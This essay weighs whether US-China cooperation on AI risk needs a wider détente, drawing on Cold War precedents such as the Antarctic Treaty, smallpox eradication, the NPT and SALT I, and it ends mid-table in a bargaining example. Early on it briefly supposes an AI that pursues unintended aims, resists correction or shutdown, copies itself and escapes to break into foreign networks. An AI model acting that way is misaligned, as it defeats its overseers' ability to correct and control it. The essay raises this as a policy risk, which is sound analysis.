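# Whether AI cooperation between the United States and China requires a broader détente

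## The question and the terms it needs

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and discussed, among other things, the risks of artificial intelligence. A new US rule took effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The two governments were looking for ways to handle a shared danger while the United States tried to slow China's progress in the same technology. Can their cooperation last while the restriction remains in place?

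Some researchers and officials who work on US-China relations think rivals can manage the risks of AI together while they are in dispute over trade, chips and Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Others think such cooperation must wait for a general easing of relations, or come as part of one. The disagreement is older than AI. Official AI talks between Washington and Beijing are only a few years old, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as nuclear weapons, disease and climate.

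Both camps can cite the Shenzhen meeting, where the presidents agreed that AI belonged on the agenda but differed over what to do about it. According to *China Focus* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, alongside farm products and energy as areas where the two countries should cooperate more. But he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

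### Which risks cross borders, and why these two governments

A government can handle many of the harms from AI without a foreign partner. If a hiring program discriminates or a chatbot gives bad medical advice, for example, the government can deal with the company responsible. The case for cooperation rests on harms that a government cannot keep out by regulating its own companies.

Misuse by criminals or terrorists is the clearest of these. A model that can help someone attack a power grid or grow a dangerous virus is equally useful to an attacker whichever country it came from. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that American developers mostly keep their frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) closed, while Chinese developers seek wide global adoption of cheaper, open models. Anyone can download an open model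 and run it. Safeguards that Washington imposes on American companies don't affect a Chinese model running on a criminal's own computer, and Beijing has the same problem with American models.

Loss of human control is a more speculative danger, though a potentially larger one. An AI system might pursue aims its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off. If such a system could copy itself or act over the internet, a mistake in one country would become a problem in the other. Competition makes such a mistake more likely, because a developer racing a foreign rival has a reason to cut short the tests that might catch it.

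Military accidents involve the two states directly. An autonomous vessel might ram a foreign ship, or a warning system might classify an exercise as an attack, and either could start a fight that no commander had ordered. The common interest is also hardest to separate from rivalry here. Unlike a terrorist with a virus, who benefits neither government, a faster targeting system endangers both countries but gives an advantage to whichever has the better one. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so progress in civilian laboratories adds to this competition too.

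Other governments have a stake but much less leverage, because the companies that build the leading models are overwhelmingly American or Chinese. Washington and Beijing each cite the other to justify their own policies. According to ABC News, Trump has argued that stricter rules at home could let China overtake the United States. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also urged Washington to keep its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times described the essay as full of "containment provisions". Amodei had treated chip restrictions and safety as separable, but his critics in Beijing saw them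 as a single policy directed against China.

### Détente, linkage, compartmentalization and arms control

Détente is a deliberate easing of tension between rivals across many issues. The usual example is the period from about 1969 to 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements, expanded trade and held summits while remaining adversaries. An unplanned lull in tension is not détente, and neither is an agreement on a single issue.

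Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. Beijing would be using it if it refused to hold AI talks until Washington withdrew the chip rule. Its objections to the rule gave it a reason to do so. On 17 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that the rule ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", as Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in a statement carried by Global Times in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement mentioned the AI talks. Linkage can also be an offer, in which one side rewards good conduct on one subject with a concession on another.

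Compartmentalization, the opposite of linkage, means continuing work on one issue whatever happens on the others. For example, in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promoted the AI dialogue with China only days before the release of a chip rule that the Treasury had helped to write. The source for the Treasury's role is a press release by BIS (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls (government rules that forbid or license the sale of goods or services abroad). Either government can impose linkage alone by walking out of a meeting, so compartmentalization works only as long as both practise it.

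Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons between states that remain rivals. The New START treaty of 2010, for instance, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The definition does not require the parties to like each other or to have settled any other dispute. Whether rivals can reach such agreements without a wider easing of relations is a factual question, and it is the closest historical parallel to the question about AI.

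### Five levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from officials holding a meeting to foreign inspectors walking through a data centre, and people who disagree about whether it needs détente often mean different things by it. This section separates five levels of cooperation.

1. **Talks.** Officials exchange views and promise nothing further. The Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the two governments agreed in September 2026, is an example. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the American and Chinese announcements side by side, and both describe its purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". The Chinese text calls it simply the AI Dialogue.
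2. **A channel for warnings.** Each government has a direct way to tell the other that something has gone wrong. The two countries also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). Suppose an AI system escaped its developer's control and began breaking into foreign networks: the incident channel would let one capital tell the other that this was an accident before the other took it for an attack.
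3. **Exchange of testing methods.** Specialists compare how they find out what a model can do. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US side expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
4. **Matching commitments without inspection.** Each government binds itself to the same rule and takes the other's word. Both might, for example, order their own companies to check every new frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons.
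5. **Verified limits.** The two sides accept a restriction and a means of confirming that the other obeys it. They might cap the computing power that a company may use to train one model, and let inspectors or tamper-proof meters check the data centres.

Whether cooperation requires détente may well depend on how far up this list it is. Talks demand little of either government, so they are easy to start and also easy to break off when one wants to show displeasure without giving up much. A warning channel is most valuable when relations are at their worst, so one that works only in good times is close to useless. Cooperation on testing methods raises a secrecy problem, because a good test of whether a model can break into a computer network reveals something about how to break into one.

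Matching commitments raise the problem of cheating. If both governments promise to hold back a risky kind of model and only one keeps the promise, the other takes the lead. A government that cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival, may refuse a bargain that would leave both countries safer. Inspection reduces the fear of cheating but reveals sensitive information. To confirm a cap on computing power, inspectors would have to learn how many advanced chips the other side has and where it keeps them. Chinese officials would then be showing Americans how well the American export controls were working and where the gaps were. Beijing seems unlikely to agree to this while the controls are still tightening, though more limited inspection might avoid part of the difficulty.

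Everything Bessent described in November falls within the lowest three levels. That may be as much as anyone should ask for now. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", and that the presidents needed only to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Someone who agrees with her can still believe that verified limits would require a détente, even though talks do not.

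### Four claims about détente and cooperation

A remark such as "AI cooperation depends on better relations" can mean at least four things. Each requires different evidence, and a fact that supports one can count against another.

The most demanding claim is that cooperation requires détente. A record of agreements that begin only after relations ease and lapse when relations sour would support it. A single case of two hostile governments making an agreement at a low point, or keeping one through a crisis, would refute it, but the case has to involve the level of cooperation in question. A telephone line that survives a crisis is weak evidence that inspections would. The claim also becomes impossible to refute if we treat any cooperation as proof that détente was under way, so we have to judge the state of relations by other matters, such as trade, military contacts and Taiwan.

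Even then the judgement can be difficult, as it was in autumn 2026. The Shenzhen meeting was the third between Trump and Xi that year. The first two had produced a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the relationship as a "fragile rapprochement". The AI talks also took place close to the trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported a September round together with consultations on trade. Someone who thinks détente is necessary can say that the AI talks came as relations improved, while an opponent can reply that they continued through a dispute over chips, which AI depends on. Both descriptions are accurate, so cases in which relations were plainly bad are better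 evidence.

A more modest claim is that détente helps but is not necessary. No single case can establish this. It requires a comparison showing that agreements occur in both warm and cold periods, but are more common, deeper or longer-lasting in warm ones. Finding no agreements in cold periods would suggest that détente is necessary after all, while finding no difference between the periods would suggest that it doesn't help. Nearly any mixed record fits the claim, so its defenders should say how much détente helps and at which of the five levels.

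Others argue that cooperation comes first and produces détente. Officials who have made one small agreement work learn whom to call and which promises the other side keeps, and they become readier to try something larger. For this claim to hold, the agreement must precede the easing of tensions. That order alone is not enough evidence, because an agreement may come first simply because it was easy to reach. Better evidence would be records of officials who softened their position on a second issue because of their experience with the first. An agreement that ran smoothly for decades while hostility remained undiminished would count against the claim. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, made a similar argument to Ng in Shenzhen, saying that the two sides might begin with something relatively easy and so "build more mutual trust". But Chen had farm trade in mind as the easy subject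 and AI and chip controls as the contentious ones, so his argument for starting small does not imply starting with AI.

Finally, détente and cooperation may both come from a third cause, such as a shared fear or military parity, meaning that the two sides are so close in strength that neither has much hope of winning. The two would then tend to appear together although neither caused the other, and diplomats who tried to improve the general relationship to get an AI agreement would be wasting much of their effort. If this explanation is right, both should follow soon after a common scare, or after the weaker side catches up, and both should fade as the fear or the parity does. Long periods of intense fear with neither détente nor cooperation would count against it, as would a détente between plainly unequal powers that felt no common threat.

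The evidence on this from 2026 is limited. The September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter AI regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, as ChinaTechNews.com noted. That is what one would expect if fear were the cause, though trade diplomacy was also busy in those weeks. Bessent's explanation gives less support to parity as the cause. In May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted that there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were leading the race. On that account, an American lead made the talks possible, and equality might end them. The account deserves some discount because it flatters the American side, which Bessent represents, but it can be tested. If it is right, the talks should become harder to sustain as Chinese models draw level, whereas they should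 become easier if parity is the cause.

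## Agreements made without détente, 1957–1968: Antarctica, smallpox and the spread of nuclear weapons

Between 1957 and 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Berlin and Cuba and then supported opposite sides in Vietnam. Relations improved now and then, but never broadly or for long. In the same years the two governments agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica, contributed to a joint campaign against smallpox and wrote a treaty to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks cooperation requires détente has to argue either that these agreements required too little of the rivals to count, or that relations were better at the time than they look in hindsight. Each argument is plausible for some of the three cases, but not for all of them.

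### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty grew out of the International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated research on the Earth that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, took part in its Antarctic work. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. British and Argentine parties had clashed at Hope Bay in 1952. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own.

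Australia worried that Soviet scientists would stay on in its sector once the research year ended, and that Moscow would then claim the land. Shapley writes in *Antarctic Treaty* that this worry was the immediate reason for the negotiations. American newspapers speculated about Soviet launching pads on the ice, while Soviet writers warned of Western imperialists there. The historian Beck argues in *Fifty years on* that neither side had much military use for Antarctica and that each mainly wanted to deny it to the other. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. Paul Berkman notes in an essay printed beside Beck's that Eisenhower included the Soviet Union even though his joint chiefs of staff objected.

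The diplomats held about sixty secret meetings over the next eighteen months, and US–Soviet relations were poor for much of that time. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to withdraw their troops from West Berlin. On 11 May 1959, sixteen days before the original deadline, the American negotiator Paul Daniels had lunch at the Soviet embassy in Washington. According to Daniels's notes (State Department Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959*, 1959), the ambassador had studied the subject closely and foresaw no major difficulty over inspection. After two more meetings that week, Daniels thought the two governments still disagreed only about which other countries could join and how to settle disputes.

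Relations then improved. Khrushchev toured the United States in September 1959, and talks on a nuclear test ban were making progress in Geneva. When the Antarctic conference opened in October, Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that international relations had seldom seemed so warm. The twelve governments signed on 1 December. Beck considers the timing fortunate, because five months later Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the thaw ended.

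The Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, though soldiers may go there to support research. The negotiators left territorial claims unsettled. Under Article IV, a government that signs neither gives up its own claim nor accepts anyone else's, and nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim. Any of the original parties may send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its own soil, but its Antarctic stations held little that it needed to hide. American observers visited some of them in early 1964.

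The brief thaw probably made the treaty easier to sign, but negotiators had settled most of the text while the Berlin ultimatum was still running, and the treaty survived the tensions that followed. The US Senate approved it in August 1960, three months after the U-2 affair, although Senator Clair Engle called it a triumph for the Soviet Union, as Myhre recounts in *Antartic Treaty Consultative Meetings Article IX*. It came into force in June 1961, two months before East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The case therefore fits the claim that better relations help cooperation, but counts against the idea that they are necessary. However, the treaty required few sacrifices from its parties. John Heap, a British official who worked on Antarctica for nearly thirty years, thought that they had gained little from it and signed because of what they stood to lose without it.

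### Smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox everywhere. No Soviet delegation had attended the organisation's annual assembly for ten years. Moscow wanted eradication partly because travellers from Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year, although it had eliminated the disease at home by 1936. The historian Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, also sees a political motive: the WHO's main campaign at the time, against malaria, depended heavily on American money and had no role for the Soviet Union.

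Washington was unenthusiastic. The assembly adopted the goal in 1959 but allocated no special funds, and for several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field. Manela says it existed largely on paper until the Americans joined. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, disagree, arguing that national campaigns in the early 1960s reduced the disease substantially and kept governments interested. If they are right, useful work under a Soviet proposal continued through the Berlin and Cuban crises, though without much American help.

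President Lyndon Johnson committed the United States to smallpox eradication in May 1965. The malaria campaign was failing by then, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, so the White House wanted an inexpensive way to show goodwill. Their rivalry gave both superpowers a reason to contribute to smallpox eradication, even though it made cooperation difficult in other areas.

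When the intensified programme began in January 1967, smallpox was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries and territories, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in the WHO's official history. Between 1.5 and 2 million of them died. The superpowers contributed different things:

- **Vaccine.** The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses. The United States gave about 190 million, mostly to countries in west and central Africa.
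- **Money.** International spending came to $98 million. The United States paid $25 million of this directly and was also the largest contributor to the WHO's regular budget. The affected countries spent about $200 million of their own.
- **Staff.** An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme from Geneva, and Soviet, American and many other specialists worked under him. Most of the more than 150,000 field workers came from the affected countries. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples.

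Moscow had wanted a Russian in Henderson's post. Henderson recalled that when he asked the Soviet delegate, Dmitry Venediktov, to keep supplying vaccine, Venediktov replied that his side had "checked you out" and would give full support. Venediktov could promise donations only a year at a time, but they continued. Henderson took care to credit the Soviet Union in public and to raise complaints about the quality of its vaccine in private. Manela thinks it also helped that leaders in both capitals paid little attention after approving the programme, which left the work to health officials.

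The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. To confirm that the disease was gone, 22 international commissions visited 63 countries. They went to each country at least two years after its last known case. Indonesia set a precedent in 1974 by telling its commission that it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone. The WHO's assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, five months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

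Much of the intensified programme took place during the détente of the 1970s, and CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* argues that the two countries used the programme to put détente into practice. Détente may help to explain why the programme ran so smoothly, but it cannot explain why the two countries began, since the Soviet Union decided to in 1958 and the United States in 1965. Smallpox is therefore good evidence that rivals can start a joint programme without détente, but weaker evidence that they could have sustained one for a decade without it.

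### The smallpox weapon

Soviet military scientists were turning the smallpox virus into a weapon while Soviet factories were producing vaccine for the campaign. According to *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002), an institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, first worked on better smallpox immunisation and then received orders in the 1960s to develop viral weapons. The military tested biological agents in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea.

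In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a city on the Aral Sea. Ten people caught it and three died. Soviet doctors contained the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination, but the government did not report it to the WHO, although international rules required it to. The doctors' report suggested that a member of a scientific expedition had picked up the disease in a port, or that it had come from Afghanistan. Tucker and Zilinskas think a weapons test probably caused the outbreak.

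The weapons work was then legal, because the treaty in force banned only the use of biological weapons. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling them but did not provide for routine inspections. Shortly after agreeing to sign, the Soviet leadership ordered a large expansion of the programme, which employed about 60,000 people by the late 1980s. A former official of the programme told Congress, in a statement available from the Federation of American Scientists, that the Soviet Union had stockpiled dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. Eradication made smallpox a more dangerous weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating once they no longer feared the disease.

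The campaign succeeded anyway because it did not rely on Soviet good faith about weapons. Henderson's staff could test a batch of vaccine, and a commission could search a village for people with the characteristic rash. For the same reason, nobody could infer from the vaccine donations what was happening at Zagorsk. The convention, which did rely on good faith, was a matching commitment without inspection on the scale of five levels of cooperation, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale while relations were improving.

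### The spread of nuclear weapons

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers closer to nuclear war than at any other time. In June 1963 they agreed to install a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the failure of an earlier attempt at a test ban to doubts about verification, domestic pressure and the contest for public opinion. It also notes that an informal halt to testing had collapsed when Moscow resumed tests in September 1961. The 1963 treaty avoided the verification problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

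Both agreements came within ten months of the crisis, which fits the idea that a shared fear produces cooperation. Fear of a repeat of Cuba explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) less convincingly, because the two governments negotiated it mostly after 1964. By then, both worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, since each new nuclear power reduced the superpowers' control over whether a war would start. France had tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in October 1964. Moscow worried most about West Germany acquiring one.

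The main obstacle to the NPT was an American plan for a NATO multilateral force, a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several allied countries. Washington intended it to give the allies, particularly West Germany, a share in nuclear defence without bombs of their own. Moscow saw it as a step towards a German bomb. CNA describes how the two sides worked out an understanding on NATO's nuclear arrangements between 1964 and 1966. Washington abandoned the fleet, and Moscow accepted the existing practice of stationing American nuclear weapons in allied countries under American custody. Alberque (2017) shows that American and Soviet diplomats drafted the NPT together so that it would still permit this practice.

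The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over non-proliferation while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. From 1965 American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, whose air defences used Soviet missiles. On 22 September 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Soviet officials that Washington considered non-proliferation pressing and believed that Moscow also opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Soviet record of the meeting, in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, the Soviet side let Rusk speak first "for tactical reasons". In the US arms control agency's history, available from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), the chapter on the eleven months from that September is titled "Non-proliferation Breakthrough". American forces in Vietnam grew by more than 100,000 over the same period.

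The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The nuclear powers promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they do not have to admit inspectors. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* documents Italian complaints about the "second-class status" of countries without nuclear weapons, and resistance from India and Australia. American officials also warned that a country could legally come close to building a bomb under the treaty, then withdraw and build one. China denounced the treaty and did not join until 1992.

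In August 1968 Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. Johnson called off the planned start of strategic arms talks, and the Senate put off its vote on the NPT until March 1969. This serious breach in relations delayed the treaty by about half a year but did not change its terms, and the treaty came into force a year after the vote.

Of these cases, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the strongest evidence against the claim that cooperation requires détente. It dealt with nuclear weapons, which were central to the rivalry. Negotiators made their main progress during the Vietnam War, and the treaty survived the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. However, the limits subject to inspection applied to other countries, not to the United States or the Soviet Union.

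### How a limit on frontier AI compares

| | Value of what was at stake | Who bears the limits | Ease of checking | Need for continued goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Low: neither superpower had weapons there | All parties equally | Easy: a few stations, open to observers | Low |
| Smallpox eradication | High for health, low for the rivalry | Nobody; governments gave vaccine, money and staff | Easy for the disease; no check on weapons laboratories | Moderate: donations came year by year |
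| Non-Proliferation Treaty | High | Mainly countries without nuclear weapons | Moderate: inspectors track nuclear material | Low between the superpowers, higher towards everyone else |

None of these agreements required both superpowers to accept inspected limits on something they valued highly. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came closest, but both went on testing underground. An agreement by Washington and Beijing to restrict the models that their own companies train would therefore go beyond anything the United States and the Soviet Union achieved in this period. Both governments would be limiting their own work on a technology of great commercial and military value, and each would worry that the other would gain more from the agreement.

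An agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and other third parties would have more in common with the NPT. Both governments would benefit, and neither would have to give up its own best systems. But the burden would fall more heavily on China, because open release matters far more to Chinese developers than to American ones. Beijing would have to restrain a strategy that is working, whereas Washington's main concession in the 1960s was to give up a fleet it had never built. Other countries might object to an arrangement that reserved the most capable models for two powers, much as Italy and India objected to the NPT.

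Checking frontier AI would be partly like checking nuclear material, because training a leading model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide for long. But an observer in Antarctica could check compliance by looking for missiles, while an inspector who counted chips would not know what the company had trained on them. A finished model is also easy to copy, unlike plutonium. The closer parallel may be the laboratory at Zagorsk, where similar expertise served both a vaccine and a weapon. A model that finds weaknesses in software can likewise help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, so joint work on its defensive use would reveal little about its other uses.

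An AI agreement would also need more continued goodwill than the Antarctic Treaty or the NPT did. The ban on military bases in Antarctica means the same thing today as it did in 1961. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would go out of date as developers learned to train equally capable models with less, so the two governments would have to renegotiate it every year or two. Either could use each renegotiation to demand concessions on chips or Taiwan. The Soviet vaccine donations show that a yearly commitment can last, but health officials managed them with little interference from political leaders, whereas presidents are already involved in AI policy.

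## Linkage and the arms agreements of 1969–1974

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, Moscow was eager to begin the strategic arms talks that Johnson had called off after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to make the talks depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, calming the Middle East and avoiding a crisis over West Berlin. State Department historians count this approach, known as linkage, among the three main themes of Nixon's foreign policy. In May 1972 the two countries signed their first limits on their own nuclear missiles. The signing is uncertain evidence that linkage worked, because at the time American mines were closing North Vietnam's main port and North Vietnamese troops were attacking the South with Soviet weapons.

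### Arms talks as a reward

Kissinger explained the linkage policy to the Soviets before Nixon took office. On 2 January 1969 he told Boris Sedov, an intelligence officer working under diplomatic cover at the Soviet embassy, that the new administration wanted progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before committing to arms talks. His record of the conversation is in *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a volume of American diplomatic papers. Three weeks later Nixon told his National Security Council that he needed Soviet help to change Hanoi's policy, and that arms talks were "certainly the carrot".

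Nixon was more guarded in public. At a press conference on 27 January, he described two extremes: going ahead with arms talks regardless of political disputes, and refusing any arms reductions until there was progress on those disputes (Nixon 1969, *The President's News Conference*). He intended to steer between them. He argued that reducing arms would not be enough to secure peace, and cited the Middle East war of 1967 as evidence. His staff developed the argument in notes for his first meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They wrote that political conflicts had caused almost all crises, so arms talks might be dangerous if they distracted the two governments from those conflicts. They also wrote that Washington had "no preconditions", which is hard to reconcile with what Kissinger had told Sedov.

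Soviet diplomats disliked linkage. Yuri Tcherniakov, who was running the embassy in Dobrynin's absence, told a Nixon aide on 29 January that Moscow was highly sensitive to any suggestion of "blackmail". He said an earlier American attempt at linkage had so angered the Kremlin that Dobrynin had stopped reporting later ones. Tcherniakov also doubted that Moscow could deliver what Nixon wanted, because it had limited influence over Egypt and the Vietnamese communists. Moscow resisted making one set of talks wait for results in another, but Tcherniakov expected it to accept talks on all these subjects at the same time. In February, Dobrynin offered Nixon simultaneous talks on missiles and the Middle East.

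Some of Nixon's own advisers had doubts about linkage. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, told him on 7 February that demanding political concessions first might have the opposite of the intended effect. Nixon wanted better Soviet conduct before he would cooperate, but Thompson thought that agreeing to missile talks would itself make the Soviets less likely to cause trouble in Berlin. In a January briefing paper, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, of Kissinger's staff, left room for exceptions, advising the administration not to be "reluctant to compartmentalize our affairs with the USSR if that suits our interests".

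### From Helsinki to Moscow

The condition did not last long. Washington said in June 1969 that it was ready for arms talks, Moscow took until October to reply, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November, with still no settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East. In early 1970, with the talks under way, the Soviet Union began sending forces to Egypt. By Nixon's account, reported in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nixon Accuses USSR of Responsibility for Current Situation in the Mideast*, they included several squadrons of combat aircraft with Soviet pilots, 5,000 missile crew and technicians, and about 11,000 other advisers. Nixon gave these figures in February 1972 while preparing for a summit in Moscow, which he did not cancel.

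Linkage worked better over Berlin. West Germany had signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970 that accepted Europe's post-war borders, but refused to ratify it until the Soviet Union had reached a satisfactory agreement with the Western powers on West Berlin. Moscow wanted the treaty and could deliver the agreement, because it controlled the access routes through East Germany. The four powers signed the Berlin agreement in September 1971. Most of the pressure came from Bonn, although Kissinger was negotiating too. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger writes that his private line of communication with Dobrynin, "The Channel", became the main venue for US–Soviet relations in 1971, and he credits it with the Berlin agreement, a common approach to arms limitation and the plan for a summit.

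Vietnam nearly ended that plan. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam began a large offensive with Soviet-made tanks and artillery. Nixon responded with heavy bombing and, on 8 May, announced that the United States was mining Haiphong harbour, through which most Soviet supplies arrived. Moscow protested but did not withdraw its invitation. Nixon landed there two weeks later, and on 26 May he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two arms agreements:

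- **The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** allowed each country two sites for defence against missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A protocol of July 1974 reduced this to one site. The reasoning was that a country facing a strong defence would build more missiles to overcome it.
- **The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I,** froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. It also capped missile submarines, but it did not cover bombers or limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the United States had an advantage in both.

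The two governments checked compliance from outside each other's territory, mainly with satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them. The agreements' limits therefore counted as verified, the highest of the five levels of cooperation, even though no inspector visited a missile site. The 1960s agreements had required much less of the superpowers.

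### Did linkage produce the agreements?

If Nixon had applied the rule that Kissinger gave Sedov, he would not have signed the agreements in May 1972. Soviet weapons had made the North Vietnamese offensive possible, and Soviet pilots were in Egypt. Brezhnev had just as good a reason to cancel, since the Americans were blockading North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Each leader decided that the agreements mattered more than punishing the other, and the signing depended on both governments keeping arms control separate from these conflicts.

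Kissinger's defenders can reply that Brezhnev put up with the mining because of linkage. By then Moscow stood to lose trade, the arms agreements and the treaty with West Germany, which the parliament in Bonn was about to vote on. Kissinger argued for linkage in this sense at a news conference in January 1975, printed in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975). He wanted as many links as possible between the two countries, so that both had an incentive to keep relations stable. But he had described a different policy to Sedov. In 1969 he was withholding arms talks until Soviet conduct improved, whereas by 1975 he was defending cooperation as a way to improve it, much as Thompson had.

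The events of 1972 give the later version some support, but not enough to settle the matter. Nixon had visited Beijing that February, and Moscow had reason to fear that a cancelled summit would push him closer to China. It is difficult to tell how much Soviet pressure contributed to the Vietnam peace agreement of January 1973. Two years later, the State Department accused North Vietnam of illegally sending more than 160,000 troops and 400 armoured vehicles into the South. Kissinger's memoirs cannot resolve the question either. A reviewer of *White House Years* in The New York Review of Books asked whether the "design" Kissinger reconstructed was what he had planned at the time or what he later obtained.

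The military balance is another possible explanation. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles and was still building. Nixon defended SALT I on these grounds in *President Nixon's Arms Control Press Conference* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), saying that without the agreement the Soviet submarine fleet would have grown to more than 90 boats instead of the permitted 62. If limiting the Soviet buildup was his main motive, he had a reason to sign regardless of what Moscow did in Vietnam. This explanation also fits the idea that parity led to both détente and arms control, and that neither caused the other.

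SALT I is still the best evidence for the view that verified limits require détente. The superpowers accepted such limits only when they were also settling Berlin and expanding trade. However, they had agreed in 1968, before any détente, to hold the talks, and they kept them going through the Soviet deployment in Egypt. Détente seems to have made the agreement easier to finish. But the agreement did not require calm on every other issue, and it would have failed if either government had insisted on that.

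### When tying issues together makes a deal possible

Economists and political scientists tried to explain these bargains at the end of the 1970s. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that in most well-known attempts at linkage, a country used its strong position on one issue to get its way on another. Nixon did this successfully with Japan, which limited its textile exports in a bargain tied to the return of American-occupied Okinawa. But Tollison and Willett pointed out that linkage can also benefit both sides, as trade does, because each gives up something it values less for something it values more.

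Suppose countries A and B are considering two deals. Compared with no deal, X is worth +3 to A and −1 to B, while Y is worth −1 to A and +3 to B. B would refuse X on its own and A would refuse Y on its own, but both gain if they sign the two together. Now suppose B also demands a concession, Z, worth −10 to A.

| Hypothetical package | Value to A | Value to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +3 | −1 | B refuses |
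| Y alone | −1 | +3 | A refuses |
| X and Y | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| X, Y and Z | −8 | +2, plus the value of Z to B | A refuses |

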